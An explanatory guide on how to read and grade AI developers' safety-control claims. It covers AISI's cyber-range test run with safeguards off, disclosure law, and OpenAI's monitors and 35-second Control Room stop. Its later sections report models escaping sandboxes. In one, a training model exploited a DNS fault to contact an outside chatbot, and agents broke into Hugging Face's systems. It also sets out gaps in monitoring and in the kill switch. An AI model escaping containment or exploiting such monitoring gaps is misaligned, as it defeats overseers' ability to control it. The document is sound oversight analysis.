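AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the runs reported in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The paragraph that gives the results adds that they "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". This is a good example of a limitation statement because it gives the condition and then the conclusion that the condition rules out. The runs show what the models can do for someone who has removed or evaded the safeguards. They are not evidence of how often the public version would refuse to help, so they would not change the cyber safeguards row in OpenAI's own control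 matrix.

The network also had no security team, human or AI, to watch for intruders and respond to them, though its computers ran automated protection, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which might have given a team time to notice the model and cut it off. The results therefore don't show whether a team would have caught it. AISI's caveat about its earlier ranges was broader because those lacked defensive software as well as defenders.

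The setup error matters most to anyone who reads that the models "broke into" a company. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur's article for the Hindustan Times, quotes AISI as saying this amounted to starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The runs are evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they have a foothold in it, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

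Other conditions affect the result in different directions.

| Condition | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off because it worked badly in the simulation. | With it on, the network might have been harder to take over. |
| The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onward. | A fully updated network might have had fewer weaknesses. |
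| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems. | The direction is unclear, since real networks can have both more defenses and more mistakes. |
| The only goal was one password hash. | The runs do not show that the models could carry out every kind of attack on a business. |
| The models had no human guidance, and better tools or bigger budgets might have helped them. | The models may be able to do more than the runs show. |
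| AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from November 10 to 13. | The released version may perform somewhat differently. |

Readers usually see caveats as reasons to discount a result, but the fifth row is a reason to think that the models are more dangerous than the test showed. A limitation statement is more useful when the writer specifies which way a condition probably moved the result, or says that nobody knows.

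In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. With these caveats, his conclusion is suitably narrow but still alarming.

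### A boilerplate assurance

By contrast, OpenAI writes in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document on safety and testing that accompanied the model, that it uses regression testing to "make sure Astra is robust against jailbreaks found in previous testing periods". Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and regression testing means repeating old attacks to check that they still fail. The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

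The sentence limits its claim to attacks "found in previous testing periods", which excludes attacks that nobody has discovered yet. But the limit comes after "make sure" and "robust", and many readers will remember only those words. The sentence also doesn't give the number of attacks or the share that failed. A quick test for boilerplate is whether a statement could be reused elsewhere. OpenAI could reuse this sentence for its next model by changing one word, whereas AISI could not reuse its caveat about the router for any other test.

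OpenAI is more precise in *Path to Astra*, which reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures show a large improvement, and also that about one request in 12 got through. The 91.5% figure may cover different attacks from the regression tests, so it cannot simply replace the vague sentence, but a sentence with this kind of figure would be far harder to misread than "robust".

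### How limitation statements fail

Generic limitation statements are the easiest to write. "No test can cover every situation" is true of every product, so it gives a shop no reason to treat the refund agent differently from other products. Naming the most important untested case instead, such as store credit, usually fixes the problem.

Even a specific caveat helps little if it is far from the claim. A buyer who reads about the 60 blocked refunds on page 2 may never reach the note about email on page 9. The caveat should be in the same sentence or table cell as the claim, because people copy individual sentences and cells. A separate "limitations" column is easy to delete from a slide, so an export from the matrix should put the claim and its limitation in the same cell.

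Good caveats also get lost when other people summarize them, as happened to AISI's within a day or so.

| Outlet | What happened to the caveats |
|---|---|
| The Next Web | The line under the headline includes "with safeguards off". |
| Engadget | The article keeps the disabled safeguards but omits the setup error and the missing defenders. |
| Anews | One sentence late in the article covers all three, and the headline has none. |
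| Hindustan Times | The article quotes AISI on the setup error but calls the network "weakly defended". |

The Hindustan Times described the wrong network as "weakly defended", a phrase AISI had used for an older and much easier range. The headline of Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) also uses the time of the fastest run, which is about a third of the median. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* has the same figure in its headline but gives the median in the text. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) has the best treatment because it states at the top of the page that the safeguards were off.

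The refund agent's developer cannot control what journalists write, but it can publish a one-sentence summary that includes the caveat. A busy person will probably copy that sentence instead of writing a new one. Somebody should also check the brochure and the sales slides against the matrix whenever a row changes.

The worst failure is using an accurate limitation statement to excuse a deliberately misleading claim. For example, a company might print "never overpays" in large type, add an accurate footnote, and point to the footnote when a customer complains.

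### The US rule on fine print

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a consumer-protection ban on deceptive business practices, which it explains in its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983). In a guide for businesses, the FTC warns that a disclaimer alone usually isn't enough to remedy a false or deceptive claim.

In 2000, the FTC and the communications regulator, the FCC, issued a joint statement on telephone advertising. It explains that many reasonable people do not read a whole advertisement and some only glance at the headline, so accurate text below may not correct a misleading headline. Regulators must show that an advertisement is likely to mislead, but need not show that it actually deceived anyone. Leaving out a necessary qualification can also be deceptive.

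The FTC's advice on advertising disclosures fits control claims well. *.com Disclosures* (2013) recommends putting a limit in the claim itself where practical, and otherwise as close to it as possible. The FTC tells advertisers not to use a platform that has no room to show a required disclosure clearly. By that standard, the refund agent's developer should leave the claim off a banner that has room only for "blocks oversized refunds". An FTC blog post suggests that writers who struggle to word a disclosure should reconsider the claim, since a slight change may make the disclosure unnecessary. For example, changing "all refunds" to "card and bank refunds" removes the need for a footnote on store credit.

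### California's SB 53

SB 53, a 2025 California law, applies a similar idea to the most serious risks from AI. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has extra rules for large frontier developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the law bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they have implemented or complied with their own safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

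*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic" risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve specific conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A false claim about a monitor that is supposed to stop agents from escaping could fall within this definition, but a false claim about a $200 refund limit falls well outside it and is a matter for ordinary consumer law.

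The exception has two conditions, and a control matrix is relevant to both. An employee may sincerely believe that last year's test still applies, but that belief is hard to call reasonable if the matrix shows that the test expired in March. The matrix would also help a developer whose statement matched its records at the time.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion. The maximum applies to each violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, so by December courts had had less than a year to interpret terms such as "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer should check for amendments and rulings before relying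 on the exception.

Such a law could also lead companies to say less. A comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that liability for misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk, especially where their views differ from prevailing opinion. Companies would be safer saying nothing about it in interviews and blog posts than giving an honest warning that a prosecutor might later call misleading.

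The law limits that option by requiring some disclosures. Large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the involvement of any outside evaluators and the steps they took under their frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company that omits these disclosures also breaks the law. But legislators removed assessments of internal use from the public requirements, and the summaries that companies send to the state are confidential.

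The worry is therefore most convincing for voluntary remarks, such as early warnings and details about internal use. It is less convincing for the required reports, and the good-faith exception and the low penalty weaken it further. Comparing what developers published in 2025 and 2026 would help show whether they have become more guarded. A company that is nervous about claiming "our monitor stops rogue agents" can instead publish the monitor's measured detection rate with its limits, which carries less legal risk and still gives the public useful information.

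## Judging a developer's published controls from outside

A shop considering buying the refund agent can ask its developer for settings, logs and test results. But most people who want to judge a leading AI company's controls have only what the company, outside researchers and the press publish. They can still fill in a control matrix, as long as they base each status on public evidence and not on guesses about the company's private records.

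### A procedure for public documents

1. Copy out each sentence that claims a control, and split it if one part could be true without the other.
2. Mark the tense and every condition.
3. Find the evidence the developer cites, then look for evidence from anyone else.
4. Assign the highest status that this evidence supports.
5. Note what the developer has not disclosed, and which record would raise the status.

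The second step needs the most care, because companies often describe safeguards with verbs that commit them to less than they seem to. The first four phrases below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published in August 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The last comes from *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18.

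| OpenAI's words | What an outsider can take from them |
|---|---|
| "We now require stronger isolation" | There is a rule. Some jobs may still break it. |
| "defined and started implementing" | The company has done part of the work. |
| "We aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes" | There is a target, and a late alert would not make the sentence false. |
| "are expected to pause the activity" | Staff should act, but no software acts for them. |
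| "may be reviewed" | Nothing, because the sentence is true even if no review ever happens. |

The last phrase concerns OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which may review the company's decisions about whether its protections are sufficient. That phrase shouldn't have a row in the matrix. Under the fourth phrase, staff should pause the activity only if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

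News reports often simplify a developer's wording, so it helps to read the original. In August, a photo caption in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said that OpenAI "halts frontier training". According to OpenAI, its largest planned training run was on hold while smaller-scale training continued. The article's text reported this correctly, but someone who copied the caption into a matrix would have recorded a much bigger pause.

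### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

The most precise claim in the November document is that OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of being told to. The claim appears in a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had announced the system behind it, Control Room, nine days earlier.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how the stop works. Control Room gives each research job an identifier. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone has ordered a stop, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request. The delay arises because the engines handle so many requests that they store recent answers for a short time instead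 of checking each time. The 35 seconds is therefore probably the longest that an engine can rely on an outdated approval, which would make it a property of the design rather than a measured result.

As described, the design passes the enforcement test because the engine itself does the refusing, so the stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation or on a researcher remembering to build a stop function into each job. But the only public evidence that the system is on, and that every research job goes through it, is OpenAI's own account, so the row stays at "declared". News outlets in India, Russia and Japan have described Control Room, but they all relied on that account, so their reports count as one source.

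The conditions on a control matter as much as its status. The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction, so they exclude any delay before that. On September 20, a model in training found a fault in the setup of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into the alert three minutes later, but the job stopped only after 2.5 hours, as 日本時事新聞 reports. Control Room would have saved most of that time if staff had decided quickly and then struggled to carry out the stop, but very little if they spent the time deciding.

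OpenAI promised in August that when an alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff "are expected to pause" any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes. A model in a sealed environment reaching the internet sounds like such a breach. If OpenAI's staff classified it that way, the September timings show that they took far longer than the company had said they should.

The kill switch stops the model's output, but the rest of the research process may keep running without the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A program that the model had already started might therefore carry on. The 35-second claim also covers only research. OpenAI has other systems for taking down the models it serves to customers, so an agent on a customer's laptop may not stop that quickly.

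OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that the system will stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. In November, this already applied to research on the company's most advanced models but not yet to its other research, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Raj describes the same feature without mentioning that limit. The feature needs its own dated row in the matrix, because its coverage was due to change within days.

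CIOL also reports that OpenAI has not disclosed independent measurements, how often staff have used Control Room to end a job, or how many false alerts led to a stop. Independent measurements would help most. OpenAI could pick 60 live research jobs in advance, order each one to stop and publish the times. If all 60 stopped within 35 seconds, the highest plausible failure rate would be 6%, by the same calculation as for the refund check. Those results and a log showing what share of research jobs go through the system would be enough for "enforced", and also for "tested" if OpenAI had set a suitable threshold beforehand.

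### Five statements from OpenAI's November document

The table below paraphrases the 35-second claim and four other statements from the same document.

| Statement | Tense and conditions | Public evidence | Status | Needed to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research job's model output stops within 35 seconds. | Present. Research only, counted from the stop instruction. | OpenAI's description of the mechanism | Declared | Logs that show coverage, then timed stops |
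| Network barriers cut the whole research cluster off from the internet. | Present. OpenAI rebuilt the barriers after July. | OpenAI's description and its own attacks on the barriers. A model got out on September 20. | Declared | Live network settings, then a clean test of the current version |
| If monitoring detects a model on the internet, the job stops automatically. | Present. Only if the monitor notices. | In September the monitor noticed, but the job ran on for hours. | Declared | A record of an automatic stop |
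| A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. | Present. Covers the moves from research to staff use to release. | OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. | Declared | Proof that software blocks a model without a review |
| Outside testers examine the most capable models before release. | Present. Leaves out less capable models. | AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. | Declared | Proof that a release cannot go ahead without the test |

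All five rows are at "declared", but the evidence behind them varies widely. The fifth has evidence from outside OpenAI. AISI's published account of testing GPT-6.2 Astra shows that OpenAI followed the practice once, though not that anything would have blocked the model's release if nobody had tested it.

The best evidence for the safety review is that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it gives as an example of what it does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders can notice when a model isn't released, but a company can also delay a model because it is too expensive to run or no better than the last one, so the delay only weakly supports the claim about reviews.

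An approved safety case at OpenAI may not resemble one for an aircraft. In November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases. Seven weeks earlier, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called them "an aspirational north star", and the company was still working on a framework for them. Yet Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now has to be linked to an approved safety case. These statements are compatible if the documents in use today fall short of the standard OpenAI is aiming for.

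The row on network barriers has evidence for and against it. Besides the September escape, OpenAI's own agents found new paths to the internet when the company set them to attack the barriers, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Publishing these findings makes OpenAI more believable if it later reports a clean result, but a test that found ways out can't justify marking the row "tested". OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers, so outsiders need results from tests run after the repair.

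Two results help in judging the monitor. In the first, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in with its new monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. This is a sensible check, but a pass was likely because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring in response to that incident. The second result, the September alert, is better evidence because that escape was new to the monitor. Neither result covers the automatic stop, which is the control declared in this row.

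OpenAI's own matrix, if it keeps one, may have higher statuses for all five, since its engineers can open the logs and settings.

### Scoring a document and scoring a company

Several organizations have graded AI companies from public material, and their methods give credit for different things.

In Samadi's framework, which grades documents and not models, the auditor rates eight categories from 0, for something absent or purely rhetorical, to 4, for something explicit, backed by evidence and open to challenge. Each category has a weight, and the score is the sum of

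weight × rating / 4.

Samadi applies this to a passage in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In the passage, OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for each major release, plus information about safeguards for models above a certain capability level. It reserves the right to redact or summarize.

| Category | Weight | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim covers | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
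| How harm could occur | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Evidence about the model's capabilities | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Threshold and what follows from reaching it | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Safeguards and remaining risk | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Who judged the evidence and who can challenge it | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Openness about redactions and uncertainty | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Monitoring, incidents and updates | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | | 61 |

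The score comes with a separate label for confidence in the evidence. Confidence is high if the methods are public and outsiders have challenged or repeated the work, medium if outsiders can inspect the methods but key evidence stays inside the company, and low if the claim depends mainly on evidence that is redacted, unspecified or still to come. This separation is the framework's best feature, because a carefully written document can rest on evidence that nobody outside the company has seen.

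Samadi rates the OpenAI passage "medium". Under the framework's definitions, "low" seems a better fit, since the passage promises future disclosures and contains no results. A control matrix would list it as "declared". A promise can therefore score 61 out of 100 for clarity. Samadi warns against mistaking that score for a measure of safety, and also warns about companies that mention all eight categories without producing stronger evidence.

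*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers more companies in more detail. It scores the frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria concern how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The study assesses what each company commits to do, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the company does it. The scores are still useful because lawmakers increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements, and regulators can't enforce a commitment that is too vague to be violated.

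The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, lists companies' stated plans separately from their implemented safeguards in its safety index. This is close to the distinction between "declared" and "enforced", and it prevents an ambitious plan from making up for a missing safeguard. Even so, outsiders often know that a safeguard is in place only because the company has told them.

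Guidelight AI Standards is a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI, co-founded by former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In August 2026, Guidelight rated five companies from 0 to 5 on six control practices. The average score was 1.6, and Google earned little credit for a detailed roadmap.

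Google's roadmap describes controls that the company still has to build, and more detail about next year's monitor doesn't help anyone catch a misbehaving agent today. The roadmap does give outsiders something to hold Google to, and it might score fairly well on Samadi's scale. A matrix would list each item as "declared", with its due date as the expiry, which is more useful than giving the roadmap points.

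### When a company has published nothing

Companies respond to low scores by arguing that outsiders are measuring disclosure. A company can have a control without publishing anything about it, and a company that publishes little may be better protected than one that publishes a lot.

Control Room supports their case. It was already running across OpenAI's research systems when the company announced it on November 9. The week before, an assessor rating OpenAI's ability to stop a job would have had no announcement to cite and might have scored a working control as missing. METR has seen non-public material at several companies, so it can sometimes credit a control that the public doesn't know about.

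But a control that a developer doesn't mention may also be missing or incomplete. In August OpenAI disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered all of the training runs and other model use that involved tools. Before then, anyone who assumed that a careful company would monitor all of it would have been wrong. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is unproven, but a court case may bring out records that a company would not volunteer.

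Outsiders can't tell these two kinds of silence apart, but they still have to make decisions. A buyer or regulator who relies on an undisclosed control is guessing. If outsiders also gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, a company with a weak control would do better to say nothing than to report honest results, and the companies that disclosed their problems would be judged most harshly.

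The companies are still right that a low score is ambiguous, because on a scale that starts at 0, a control that failed and a control that nobody has described can get the same number. An outsider's wording should distinguish the two, as a matrix does with "no" and "unknown". Anyone can check the statement "OpenAI has published no timed tests of Control Room" against the public record and correct it, but "OpenAI has not tested Control Room" is a claim about what happens inside the company, and the person making it would need evidence too.

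The same caution applies when a score goes up. A company that rises from 1 to 3 in a year may have built two new controls, or it may have described two existing ones for the first time. Both give the reader more information, but only new controls make the systems safer. If the company gives each control's start date, the reader can tell which happened.

### What can stay confidential

A company has good reason to withhold details that could weaken a control if published, such as the exact signals that trigger a monitor, the questions in a test it plans to reuse, or a weakness it hasn't repaired. It also has to protect the personal data of customers and staff. Publishing any of this information could do harm and would help few honest readers.

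A developer has a much weaker case for hiding whether a control is on, when someone last tested it, or whether it passed. The case for hiding coverage is in between. If a company announces that it monitors only 0.02% of one kind of traffic, it tells an insider where to misbehave. A range such as "under 1%" would warn the public almost as well and tell the insider less.

Samadi's rules for missing information are a good starting point. A category the document doesn't report gets little or no credit, even though the company may have done the work. A redacted category can get partial credit if the company explains what it withheld and why, and leaves enough for readers to follow the argument. Samadi suggests that even a heavily redacted disclosure should name the kind of test, the type of safeguard, the people who made the decision and their view of the remaining risk, details that wouldn't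 help an attacker much.

On November 16, OpenAI signed up four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, for a first round of assessments inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms Apollo published. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers.

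The last term is especially useful for a matrix, since "the developer declined to confirm this" is more informative than an empty cell. Other terms are more restrictive. Transluce can't publicly share results about internal-only models, so its report may leave out the systems that outsiders know least about. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. thezvi thinks the assessments are worthwhile but points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The safety reviews row in the table above will therefore probably stay at "declared" even after all the reports are out.

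The refund agent's developer has a smaller secret, the daily total at which its payment server stops refunds. The developer can publish the row like this.

| Field | Public entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The payment server stops the agent's refunds for the day once they reach a set total. |
| Withheld | The total, and the settings and logs that would reveal it |
| Reason | Someone who knew the total could keep fraudulent claims below it. |
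| Who has seen it | The developer's internal security team |
| Status in the developer's matrix | Enforced |
| Status on public evidence | Declared |
| How to see more | A shop can read the records after signing a confidentiality agreement. |

When the developer publishes both "declared" and "enforced" in a control's row, a shop can decide whether the money at stake justifies signing an agreement and reading the logs. The shop wouldn't know there were records to ask for if the row listed only "declared", and publishing only "enforced" would leave readers to take the developer's word for evidence they can't open.

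Developers are most likely to abuse the field that gives the reason for withholding information. They could cite "commercially sensitive" or "for security purposes" for almost any record, including a failed test. The entry should name the harm that publication would cause, as this one does, so that an outsider can dispute it. A shop might accept that the total has to stay secret but still ask why the developer can't publish the number of days on which the server stopped payments.
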